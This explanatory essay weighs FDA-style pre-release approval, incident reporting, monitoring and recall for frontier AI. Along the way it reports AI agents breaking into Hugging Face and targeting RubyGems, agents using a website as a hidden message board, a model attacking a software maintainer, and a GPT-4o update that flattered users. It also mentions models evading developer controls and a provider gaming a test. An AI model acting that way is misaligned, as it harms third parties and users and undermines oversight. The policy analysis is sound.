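*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) applies this reasoning to drug trials. Approving an ineffective drug exposes patients to side effects without helping them, while rejecting an effective one leaves their disease untreated. The researchers estimated both harms from American data on death and disability, then calculated which trial design would cause the least expected harm. The results below come from an earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015).

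| Disease | Severity, from 0 to 1 | Best chance of passing an ineffective drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Heart disease caused by high blood pressure | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The usual threshold is 2.5 percent for every disease. On these figures, that is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer, which is rated as mild because severity is averaged over everyone who has the disease.

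On the same scale, the researchers rate the harm from side effects at 0.07 for every drug. For pancreatic cancer, *B* is 0.71 and *H* is 0.07, so the simple rule would approve a drug with up to a 91 percent chance of being useless. For prostate cancer, the limit would be 42 percent. The 27.9 percent in the table is the share of useless drugs that would pass the trial.

A limit of 91 percent suggests that the estimate of *H* is too low. The estimate leaves out the price of the drug, the chance that patients miss a better treatment, and the weaker incentive for companies to find something that works. Many cancer drugs also have worse side effects than the average treatment. The calculation assumes that half of the drugs tested work, which is probably too high for pancreatic cancer. The exact percentages therefore deserve little trust, but the argument for a more lenient threshold when patients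 have no other hope is sound.

The FDA allows somewhat for how serious a disease is through accelerated approval. In January 2026 it issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which can combine new results with earlier evidence. But the first design method in the draft still matches the usual Type I error rate, according to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog.

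### How a veto changes what firms test

The firm takes the pass mark into account when it decides how long to test and when to apply. The simple rule does not account for this, because it treats the evidence as given.

In Carpenter and Ting's model, a firm knows more about its product than the regulator does, and it can run another test, apply for approval or give up. Firms with the most promising products and early results tend to apply first, while the others test further or give up. The regulator's power to veto products therefore improves the pool of applications before any official reads one. It deters firms from submitting the worst products, but the regulator often can't tell a product that just meets its standard from one that falls slightly short.

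The model also predicts that bad approvals will be more common among small firms after long testing and among large firms after short testing. When a small firm pays for long testing it can barely afford, the regulator takes this as a sign of confidence in the product and becomes more willing to approve it, sometimes wrongly. Long testing reveals less about a large firm, which can easily afford it. Carpenter and Ting found support for the first prediction in FDA data, where larger firms had fewer bad approvals among drugs with long testing. Support for the second was weak, since the only statistically significant result came from a sample of 18 drugs.

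Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, examine how the regulator's powers affect testing. In their model, a firm pays for the tests and profits from approval whether or not the product is good. It keeps testing until the evidence is either strong enough to win approval or so weak that success looks too unlikely to justify more spending.

If the firm can apply only once and the regulator must say yes or no, the firm stops testing as soon as the evidence reaches the simple rule's pass mark. When *H* is 9*B*, that mark is a 90 percent chance that the product is good. A regulator that can keep asking for more tests will require a higher chance, such as 95 percent, because it doesn't pay for the tests. But the higher pass mark also makes firms give up sooner on doubtful products, including some that would have turned out well.

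Henry and Ottaviani find that the regulator and firms both do better if the regulator commits in advance to a standard somewhat lower than it would otherwise require. Firms then test doubtful products for longer. If tests cost nothing and delay did no harm, this would eliminate both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections. But when tests are expensive or delay does serious harm, society can be better off if the firm decides when to stop testing and the regulator makes only a single yes-or-no decision.

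For AI, these results favour publishing the pass mark before developers start testing. A secret standard like the NSA's lacks that advantage. In both models, the regulator can see the tests. Henry and Ottaviani get the same results if the firm keeps its findings private and later discloses them in a form the regulator can verify, but only if the regulator knows how long the research lasted. This is another reason to make AI developers register important tests in advance.

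Developers can also evade a badly designed pass mark. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) gives the example of a provider that passes a test by mixing two models that would each fail it. The paper also works out which kinds of threshold a regulator can enforce when developers have information that the regulator lacks.

### Economic models of approval for AI

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model approval for AI itself in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. A developer can release its product to everyone or try it on a limited group first. A larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the product is. The developer is more optimistic than the rest of society and doesn't take full account of harm to others, so it makes the wrong choices about testing and release.

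A tax on future harm, which economists often recommend in such cases, will hardly change the plans of a developer that believes its product is harmless, and the regulator can't observe what the developer believes. Guerreiro and colleagues instead propose that the regulator first decide whether the product can go straight to release or needs a limited trial. After a trial, the regulator would decide whether to allow full release or withdraw the product. In their model, this achieves the best possible outcome for society.

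In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough, and preferred compulsory testing combined with liability for harm. Their newer policy instead combines testing with the power to refuse approval, as drug regulation does.

The result depends on some convenient assumptions. The model equates the regulator's beliefs about risk with society's, which rules out a regulator that is too pessimistic. It also assumes that harm to outsiders grows in proportion to the number of users, which makes a small trial fairly safe. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face caused harm while very few people were using them. A limited trial of such an AI model needs strong containment as well as few users.

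Other economists disagree about whether to wait. Guerreiro and colleagues describe a 2024 model by Acemoglu and Lensman in which society learns about the risk of disaster as time passes, which favours delay. In another 2024 model, by Gans, society learns by using the technology, which can favour faster release if the decision is reversible. The disagreement is partly factual, since waiting is useful if researchers can find faults in the laboratory but not if the faults appear only in real use. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025) propose a compromise in which the regulator adjusts the limit on a product's use as evidence comes in.

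### The case against making people wait

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 essay responding to Kevin Hassett's remark about FDA-style approval, argues that public blame will make regulators too strict. People blame the FDA when a drug it approved does harm, but they rarely blame it for the "invisible graveyard" of patients who died waiting for a good one. In 1988, more than 1,000 patients and activists protested outside the agency's headquarters to demand experimental AIDS treatments. In the simple rule, officials act as if *B* were smaller than it is.

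The essay argues that delay would be even worse for AI than for drugs. A typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop and register, whereas many models last only 10 to 15 months. A late model could also hold back medicine, cybersecurity and scientific research at once, while a late drug hurts people with one disease.

If a product is useful for a year, a review of several months does destroy much of its value. But comparing years with months exaggerates the problem, because the 10 to 15 years include discovery and trials as well as the FDA's review. People can also keep using older models during a review, so they lose only the improvement.

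The length of the review therefore matters as much as the pass mark. Suppose a good model delivers its benefit evenly over 12 months, *H* is 9*B*, and the review never refuses a good model. The table shows the best choice for different probabilities that the model is harmful.

| Review | Release at once | Review first | Refuse without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, catches half of harmful models | Below 1.8% | 1.8% to 17% | Above 17% |
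| Six months, catches half | Below 10% | Never | Above 10% |
| Six months, catches 90% | Below 5.8% | 5.8% to 36% | Above 36% |

A slow review that catches only half of harmful models is useless here, as the essay would predict, but a quick one is worth having even when the risk is fairly low. If *H* is 999*B*, the one-month review is worthwhile once the chance of harm exceeds about 1 in 6,000.

The table leaves out a serious drawback of reviews, which is that their delays can add up. If developers can't use a model to build its successor while they wait, a one-month review of each generation would put them a year behind after 12 generations. A regulator could reduce this delay by allowing closely monitored internal use during the review.

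### Why the comparison with drug delays has limits

Someone who takes a drug accepts a risk in return for a possible benefit, but the software maintainer whom Mythos 5 attacked hadn't accepted any risk. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that people can avoid the harm an AI product does to its users by not buying it, but can't avoid harm from other people's use of it. Buyers and developers therefore have too little reason to count all of *H* when they decide for themselves, just as officials who fear blame have too little reason to count all of *B*.

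Some harms from AI may also be irreversible. A regulator that wrongly delays a model can approve it later, but it can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have copied. This justifies extra caution about such releases, but delay can do irreversible harm too, as AIDS patients argued when they pressed for faster drug approval.

Reviews can be short, as the 30 days in the June executive order show, and defenders of computer systems can use that time. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a contest between these defenders and attackers, and finds that giving defenders a new model first, for a limited period, can be better than releasing it to everyone at once. The benefit depends on how much more capable the new model is than the last one. The essay against approval also accepts early access for defenders, so it is closer to its critics' position than its title suggests. The critics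 would let the government extend the wait if a model did badly in testing, while the essay would leave testing voluntary.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

All the calculations above require a probability of harm, which a regulator may not have. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two versions of this problem. Under what economists call Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. Under deep ambiguity, they can't list all the possible events either.

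Suppose *H* is 999*B*, so the pass mark is 0.1 percent. One expert puts the chance of harm at 0.01 percent and another at 5 percent. Under the rule, the regulator should approve if it believes the first expert and refuse if it believes the second. Averaging the two estimates gives about 2.5 percent, which is still far above the pass mark, so the more worried expert in effect decides the case.

One response is to check whether the upper end of a risk estimate, not just its average, is below the threshold, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests developers could do. The paper adds that regulators can forbid particular uses, for example in health care or lending, where the estimates are very uncertain. This caution is reasonable for a single use, but applying it to whole general-purpose models could lead regulators to refuse almost all of them.

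Bank regulators use stress tests to check whether a bank would survive a specified disaster, without estimating how likely the disaster is. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI red teaming to these tests and point out that, in both, testers mostly examine dangers they have already imagined. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that being able to describe how a model might end the world does not justify the strictest possible rule, and that any worst-case analysis should consider how people would respond to the danger.

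Regulators can also set a limit on expected harm and try to estimate that harm from its parts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the number of attacks a year by the chance that each succeeds and the damage each success causes, then subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attacks a year, 2 percent succeed and each success costs $5 million, for a total of $100 million. With a new model they make 1,500 attacks and 3 percent succeed, for a total of $225 million. The model has added $125 million of expected harm. If restricting it to vetted customers would cut that by four fifths, to $25 million, a regulator with a limit of $50 million in added harm could approve the restricted version and refuse public release. The same pass mark can therefore lead to different decisions depending on who gets access.

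Real estimates are much less precise. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime causes $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose many of the other numbers themselves, including the effect of restricting access, and present them as illustrations. Their method is still useful because a regulator who follows it has to write down assumptions that others can challenge.

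A shared method would also make companies' own thresholds easier to compare. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI's threshold for serious hacking risk depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm it would add. The same model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no hacking threshold. A common minimum would reduce companies' temptation to match their most lenient competitor.

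For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support any number, so a regulator would have to rely on tests of dangerous abilities and restrict access when the results were worrying. For models that speed up AI research, they would measure the normal rate of AI progress and flag a model that clearly exceeded it. That avoids guessing the probability of a disaster, but the warning may come only after progress has accelerated.

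## Watching released models and withdrawing them

Any pass mark will let some harmful models through, so a regulator also has to monitor models after release and be able to withdraw them.

Suppose an AI agent that pays a company's bills starts paying forged invoices. The regulator needs a rule that makes this a reportable event and requires someone who knows about it to report it. An employee who speaks up should not lose her job. An official then has to notice that five other companies using the same model have reported similar payments. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) calls this kind of reporting an early warning system. Someone must then fix the model or switch it off for the warning to be useful.

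### Lessons from aviation, vaccines and computer security

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* looked at how other industries collect such reports. In American aviation, NASA gathers confidential reports of safety problems for the FAA, and people who file them can get some protection from penalties. Reporting of bad reactions to vaccines seems to be much patchier, even where the law requires it.

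The California Report concludes that reporting works best when those who report also want the problem fixed or get something in return. Pilots want safe aircraft because they fly in them. An AI developer would like to hear about its rivals' accidents, but reporting its own may bring bad publicity and lawsuits.

Reports also cost money to investigate. The federal cybersecurity agency expects to spend billions of dollars over ten years handling compulsory reports of computer attacks, although the benefits are probably far larger. The California Report recommends starting with a short list of reportable harms and revising it often, so that trivial reports don't overwhelm officials. It would make reporting compulsory for developers and voluntary for users.

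### What developers must report now

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen parameters or loss of control, a catastrophe, or some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), or a suitable authority such as the police for the 24-hour report |
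| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Incidents similar to California's | 72 hours | The state |
| EU rules for models with systemic risk | Death, or serious harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment | "Without undue delay", which the code of practice sets at 2 to 15 days | The Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
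| EU rules for high-risk systems, in practice from December 2027 | The same harms | Usually 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for the gravest cases | National authorities |

Illinois's law requires incident reports too. There is no published count of reports under any of these rules. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, the law exempts California's incident reports from the state's public records law and requires Cal OES to publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

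In an early test of SB 53, state officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The Institute for Law & AI, in its *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, attributes the high threshold to how the law defines its four categories of incident. Three require that someone has already been hurt or that a catastrophe has happened. The fourth, deception, counts only if it shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which a developer can hardly judge with confidence. If a foreign government stole a model's parameters and nobody was injured, the developer would therefore not have to report it.

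A short list of reportable events can include more than disasters. The institute would require a report whenever a model gets around its developer's controls or attacks a computer system on its own, whether or not anyone is harmed. These events are fairly easy to recognise. The institute would also let Cal OES add new categories and demand records, since the law now requires little more than a date and a "short and plain" description.

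OpenAI itself asked California in August to expand the law's safeguards, according to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026). In November the state published recommendations, which are not yet law, that include wider incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, but Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that similar incidents could go unreported. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The Commission says serious cybersecurity breaches count too, but its guidelines are not binding. The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, which may exclude the unreleased prototype that did most of the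 hacking. The case for reporting this break-in was stronger because it also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on 9 July, two days before the agents broke in.

OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Outside security researchers revealed it in September, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws. The company also did not report a case in which its agents used a German-language website as a message board. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting its duty to report incidents rather narrowly.

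The AI Office can at least ask companies for information. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after finding the documents they had volunteered about their agents' attacks insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents.

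### Who would notice a harmful model

The AI Now Institute points out that AI is also harder to monitor because it has no gatekeepers such as doctors and insurers. A pharmacist may notice that three customers on the same pill have the same rash, but chatbot users have no such intermediary. The person harmed is often not the user. For example, a job applicant whom a program rejects may never learn that a program was involved.

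The cause of an error is also hard to trace. If a hospital's AI tool recommends ten times the right dose, the fault could be in the model, the toolmaker's instructions, the patient's record or the nurse's question. The same request may produce a correct answer the next time. A regulator could require toolmakers to record the model version, instructions and inputs behind each answer. Investigators could then repeat the request thousands of times, changing one part at a time, which drug investigators cannot do with a patient.

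Because one model is part of many products, a mistake in a hospital could be the first sign of a fault that also affects a bank. The California Report therefore recommends sharing findings with companies throughout the supply chain. Rival developers need them too, since a trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others.

Developers of hosted models, which run on computers the developer controls, can search records of the conversations, so unlike drug companies, they know how often their product was used as well as how often it failed. Suppose a new version doubles the rate of dangerous medical advice from 1 to 2 in 100,000 conversations. In 100,000 conversations, the developer would expect two cases instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. In 10 million conversations, which a popular chatbot can have within hours, it would expect 200 cases instead of 100,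 and chance would almost never produce such a gap.

These records do not show whether anyone followed the advice. When people run open-weight models themselves, the developer has no records. The California Report suggests that websites offering such models could publish download counts, which would at least show how widely a faulty model had spread.

Outside researchers can find faults that a developer misses or does not disclose, as the RubyGems case shows. But companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, and researchers who break them risk losing their accounts or being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for legal protection for this research.

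Employees who report dangers need protection as well. Late amendments narrowed SB 53, which now mainly protects employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An engineer on another team who found a problem would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking and may not help if the danger breaks no law. Covering all employees and contractors would be a simple improvement.

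### Patches, restrictions and shutdowns

| Measure | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Warning or ban on certain uses | The developer can display it and block some forbidden requests | Users can ignore it |
| Patch, such as a new filter or a retrained version | Can reach every user at once | Reaches only people who install it |
| Restricted access | The developer can admit only vetted customers, or switch off a tool such as web browsing | Impossible for copies people already have |
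| Shutdown or recall | The developer stops running the model | Websites can remove it, but existing copies still work |

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 shows how quickly a developer can act. By the company's own account, its tests had looked good and a small group of users had liked the new version, though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The withdrawal then went as follows:

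1. On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began sending the update to ChatGPT users. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.
2. By Sunday, complaints and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery.
3. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

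The withdrawal was quick because OpenAI controlled every copy and still had the old version. By contrast, patients who took Vioxx had tablets at home, and the FDA needed more than two years to remove Makena against its maker's wishes. OpenAI took longer to recognise the problem than to fix it. Its trial on users missed the fault partly because people tend to like flattery.

Replacing a model can take much longer than switching it off. The Institute for Law & AI describes how the US Defense Department removed Anthropic's products in 2026. Contract talks broke down because Anthropic would not allow the use of its Claude model for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he intended to exclude the company, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk. The department then set a 180-day deadline for removing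 Anthropic's products from its systems and barred its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

This dispute was about permitted uses rather than a fault in the model, and Anthropic is still challenging the designation in court. But the deadline suggests how long a large organisation may need to replace a model built into its systems. Immediately shutting down a model used in hospitals could itself harm patients. A regulator should therefore be able to order smaller steps, such as disabling one function, and makers of critical products should have a backup ready.

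Unlike the EU's AI Act, SB 53 gives officials no power to restrict or withdraw a model. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a July 2025 version of the bill would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency, but the final law has no such requirement. Under the state's November recommendations, companies would need independently verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

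No such order could recall an open-weight model. In the Fast Company article *You can’t recall AI like a defective drug*, Hoque considers this one of the main reasons drug regulation is the wrong model for AI. He adds that even hosted models can be partly copied. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that three Chinese companies had used 24,000 accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. Shutting down Claude would not affect those models.

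Hoque is right about open-weight models, but his argument is much weaker for hosted ones, which a developer can withdraw faster than any drug. Regulators can also ban the sale of products built on open-weight models, such as a hospital tool, even if they can't recall the models themselves.

### When monitoring can replace testing

If a developer can withdraw a model within a day, a regulator might accept a shorter review before release in return for close monitoring afterwards. Whether this is a good trade depends largely on how long any harm goes unnoticed.

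Suppose a good model brings $1 million of benefit a day, a harmful one does $9 million of net damage a day, and there is a 10 percent chance that the model is harmful. A 30-day review that catches every harmful model costs 0.9 × 30 × $1 million, or $27 million, in expected benefits. Without the review, if monitoring leads to a harmful model's withdrawal after four days, the expected damage is 0.1 × 4 × $9 million, or $3.6 million. If withdrawal takes 60 days, the expected damage is $54 million, and the review is the better choice. The two options have the same expected cost when withdrawal takes 30 days.

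Monitoring can reasonably replace some tests when harm is easy to see, builds up gradually and can be corrected, as when a chatbot invents quotations. The regulator should require proof before release that the monitoring and the shutdown procedure work, and that staff will act on an alert rather than let the activity continue, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face break-in.

The California Report also raises the opposite trade, in which developers could be exempt from compulsory incident reports if they test a model enough before release and publish a summary. This seems unwise because incident reports are most useful for faults that tests miss, as with the GPT-4o update, which passed its tests.

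Short tests and user reports can both miss some harms. If long conversations with a chatbot slightly increased depression, short tests would not show it and few users would think to report it. The developer could find out by giving the new version to a random half of the users who agree to take part and following both groups for several months.

Monitoring a model after release cannot justify lighter testing beforehand when a single failure could cause a disaster, such as a biological attack, or when the developer plans to publish the parameters of a model that could contribute to one.

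## Who examines, who pays and what the courts allow

Tests, pass marks and monitoring rules need someone with the skill to apply them and the authority to enforce the results, and no American agency has both for general-purpose AI.

### Four possible examiners

Congress could create a new body. A bipartisan Senate bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, would set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to test frontier models for extreme risks before deployment, according to MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. A new office could concentrate on AI, but it would start without experts and have to compete with developers to hire them.

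An existing agency could start sooner than a new one. In a 2025 bill, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose the Department of Energy, which runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and does national security research. The department would have to use its test results to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress within 360 days of the bill becoming law. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* predicts that both industry and civil-liberties groups will question why an energy department should approve AI.

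A third option is to license private assessors. Under a House discussion draft described by Roll Call (2026), the largest developers would have to hire an "independent verification organization" to check twice a year whether they obeyed the law and had adequate safety frameworks. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Private firms can hire faster and pay more than a government, but these assessors would depend on their clients for income, as Europe's notified bodies do.

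There are also very few such assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules because it relied on certified assessors and test methods that did not yet exist and would take years to develop. *Governing Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would start with government examiners. Private assessors could help them later, once the market for assessors was strong enough to resist control by the industry being assessed.

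The fourth option is to station examiners inside the companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* imagines how this would work at a fictional developer, Unicorn AI:

1. A team of 10 to 12 federal examiners works at the company permanently. They can read internal test results and records of who raised which concerns, but they do not run the company or approve its research.
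2. Unicorn gives 45 days' notice before its staff start using a new model. A separate team from a national laboratory then has 30 days to test the model without its safeguards, and can get more time only for good reason.
3. The testers find that the model is better at hacking than Unicorn's own tests had indicated. The lead examiner sends a letter, and Unicorn has seven days to propose a remedy.
4. Unicorn stops internal use while it carries out the remedy, because its published safety framework requires this above a certain level of hacking ability.

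Keeping the resident examiners and the visiting testers on separate teams is a good idea. Resident examiners would notice if a test that used to take six weeks took two, while visiting testers could compare models from every developer and would be less likely to befriend a developer's staff.

Banks already have resident examiners, with mixed results. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time. Examiners at an AI company would need a deadline for each serious finding and the power to halt work if the company missed it.

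### The framework of November 2026

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a short proposal from November 2026, combines resident examiners with a common scale of danger. It names no author or organisation, so it is unclear who would be responsible for filling in the details.

The first part of the proposal would set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and require safeguards for each level. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the levels within six months and test them against real incidents. The levels are modelled on the government's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and its biosafety levels for laboratories.

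A common scale would stop each developer from deciding for itself what counts as dangerous, as happens now. But six months is very little time. Officials can sort a nuclear facility largely by how much radioactive material it holds, but nobody has a comparable quantity to measure for loss of control.

The second part would place federal examiners at companies that develop the most advanced models and give the examiners full access to facilities and models. They would review safeguards while a model was being built but would have no say over content moderation or business decisions. The framework does not explicitly let them block a release, so it is closer to bank supervision than to a system requiring approval before release.

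The third part covers AI in high-risk military and intelligence work. These systems would need independent testing before deployment, and contractors would have to disclose known risks. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face penalties and lawsuits. Legal protections written for makers of conventional weapons may shield them now.

Other proposals from that autumn overlap with this one. Senator Maria Cantwell's plan calls for mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). A coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate to let the government, not the companies, set the standards.

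### Staff and budgets

The government's AI testing operation is tiny compared with the FDA. The figures below are approximate, and the FDA's predate its 2025 job cuts.

| Body | Yearly budget | Staff | Can it refuse a product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug programme | $2.3 billion, about two thirds of it from company fees | More than 5,000 in the drug centre | Yes |
| FDA device programme | $800 million, less than half of it from company fees | About 2,000 in the device centre | Yes |
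| Britain's AI Security Institute (2025) | £66 million | More than 100 technical staff | No |
| US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI (2024) | Up to $10 million | A few dozen | No |

According to Roll Call, the House draft would authorise $100 million a year for the American centre from 2027 to 2029, as well as licence fees from private assessors and higher pay for experts. It would also end the centre's legal authority three years after the bill became law, which could discourage the experts it needs from joining.

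Unicorn is the twelfth company in the fictional scheme. Twelve resident teams would need 120 to 144 examiners. If each examiner cost $400,000 a year in pay and overheads, 144 would cost about $58 million a year, more than half of the proposed budget, excluding the cost of testing models.

### How fees shortened drug reviews

In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire reviewers, in return for the review deadlines. In the 2025 budget year, a company paid about $4.3 million to file a drug approval application with clinical data. The Government Accountability Office (2002) found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

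The extra staff probably mattered more than who paid for them. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter and colleagues, 2003) found that reviews got faster as the FDA's staff grew, whatever the source of the money. Tax money could therefore have bought much the same improvement, if Congress had been willing to spend it.

Some evidence suggests that the fees drug companies pay do not make the FDA dependent on industry. A company pays the same application fee whether the agency approves or refuses its drug, and the FDA refused about half of new drugs on their first application long after the fees began. The Government Accountability Office found that safety withdrawals rose only slightly, from 3.1 percent of drugs approved in the eight years before the fees to 3.5 percent in the eight years after.

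There is better evidence that fees influence the FDA's priorities. The FDA negotiates the terms of the fee programme with industry every five years. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) objects that the agency must also account for its budget to the companies that pay the fees. Until 2002, the law let the FDA use drug fees to hire more people to approve drugs like Vioxx, but not to monitor the effects of medicines already on sale.

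Regulators also have ties with industry that do not depend on fees. Bien and Prasad (2016) followed FDA medical reviewers of cancer and blood drugs, and found that 15 of the 26 who left the agency later worked or consulted for drug companies. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, against the advice of its outside experts. Congressional investigators later counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in one year between the agency and the manufacturer. Some contact helps companies design better trials, but this was a lot, and the FDA had not properly documented all of it.

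A further problem with funding an AI regulator through fees is that a handful of developers would pay most of them. It would be better for Congress to set the budget and charge each large developer a share according to its size, without negotiating the regulator's targets with developers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. The law should also let an AI regulator spend the money on monitoring from the start.

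### When utilities write the safety plan

Several AI proposals would have developers write safety frameworks and officials approve them. California has tried this with its electric utilities, whose power lines have started some of the state's worst wildfires. Under laws from 2018 and 2019, each large utility writes a plan to prevent fires, for instance by trimming trees, insulating wires and cutting the power in high winds. A state office reviews the plan and can demand changes.

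A utility that gets approval and meets some other conditions receives a safety certificate. The certificate makes it easier for the utility to pass the cost of a fire on to customers and limits how much it must repay to a $21 billion state wildfire fund.

The California State Auditor reported in March 2022 that the office had approved seriously deficient plans, some of which did not show that work would start where the risk was highest. Southern California Edison received a safety certificate in December 2024. Less than a month later, a fire that its equipment may have started killed 19 people near Los Angeles.

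The system has also done some good. It made utilities, which know their own equipment best, publish their plans and data. Pacific Gas and Electric reported that 68 percent fewer fires started in 2022 on lines with new settings that cut the power within a tenth of a second of a fault. But approving a plan does not show that the company will carry it out or that the plan is enough. An AI regulator would have to inspect developers' work, and an approved framework alone should not protect a developer from paying for harm.

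### Does approval favour large companies?

Suppose testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year. That is 0.2 percent of spending for a developer that spends $10 billion a year, but 20 percent for one that spends $100 million. The smaller company might give up or sell itself to the larger one.

Drug regulation seems to have favored large companies. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, found that the stricter rules after 1962 sharply reduced the research productivity of small American drug companies. Large companies suffered much less, partly because they faced less competition. Small companies still discover many new drugs, but they often sell or license them to large ones, which can afford the final trials and know how to deal with the FDA.

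Rogers (2022), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied types of medical device that the FDA had moved to a lower risk class. Innovation rose compared with similar types that were not moved, especially among small and inexperienced firms. More companies entered the market, and prices of the procedures that used the devices fell. Serious injuries and deaths did not measurably increase. But the FDA chooses which devices to move and presumably picks those it already understands well, so the result may not hold for frontier AI.

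The FDA gives small companies discounts on review fees. In 2025, a small device maker paid about $6,000 for a 510(k) review instead of $24,000. The discount helps little when testing is the main cost.

A better reply is to put the heaviest duties only on the largest developers. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains how the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, does this with three tiers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish reports and disclose incidents. Large developers would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Only developers in the top tier, which has thresholds of $5 billion for revenue and $10 billion for AI development spending, would need continuous assessment by a licensed private body. About five companies would be in that tier.

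The bill is mainly a disclosure law, but an approval law could use the same tiers. This would largely resolve the competition concern, since a company with billions in revenue can afford the tests. But the regulator would also need the power, which the European Commission has, to cover a smaller developer whose model is unusually capable.

### Is releasing a model protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to speak (prior restraints). Whether requiring approval for AI models is a prior restraint depends partly on whether a model is speech.

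The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s, the government required Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, to get a licence before publishing his encryption program. A federal court agreed that the program's source code was speech, because people use source code to communicate ideas. On appeal, the judges did not extend this to object code, the version that instructs a machine. The appeal ruling is not binding precedent.

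In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude from such cases that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its parameters. This seems plausible, because a person can read an algorithm and learn from it, whereas the parameters are billions of numbers that mean little to a reader. But researchers study published parameters, and no court has settled the question. Text that people write with a model's help is probably protected.

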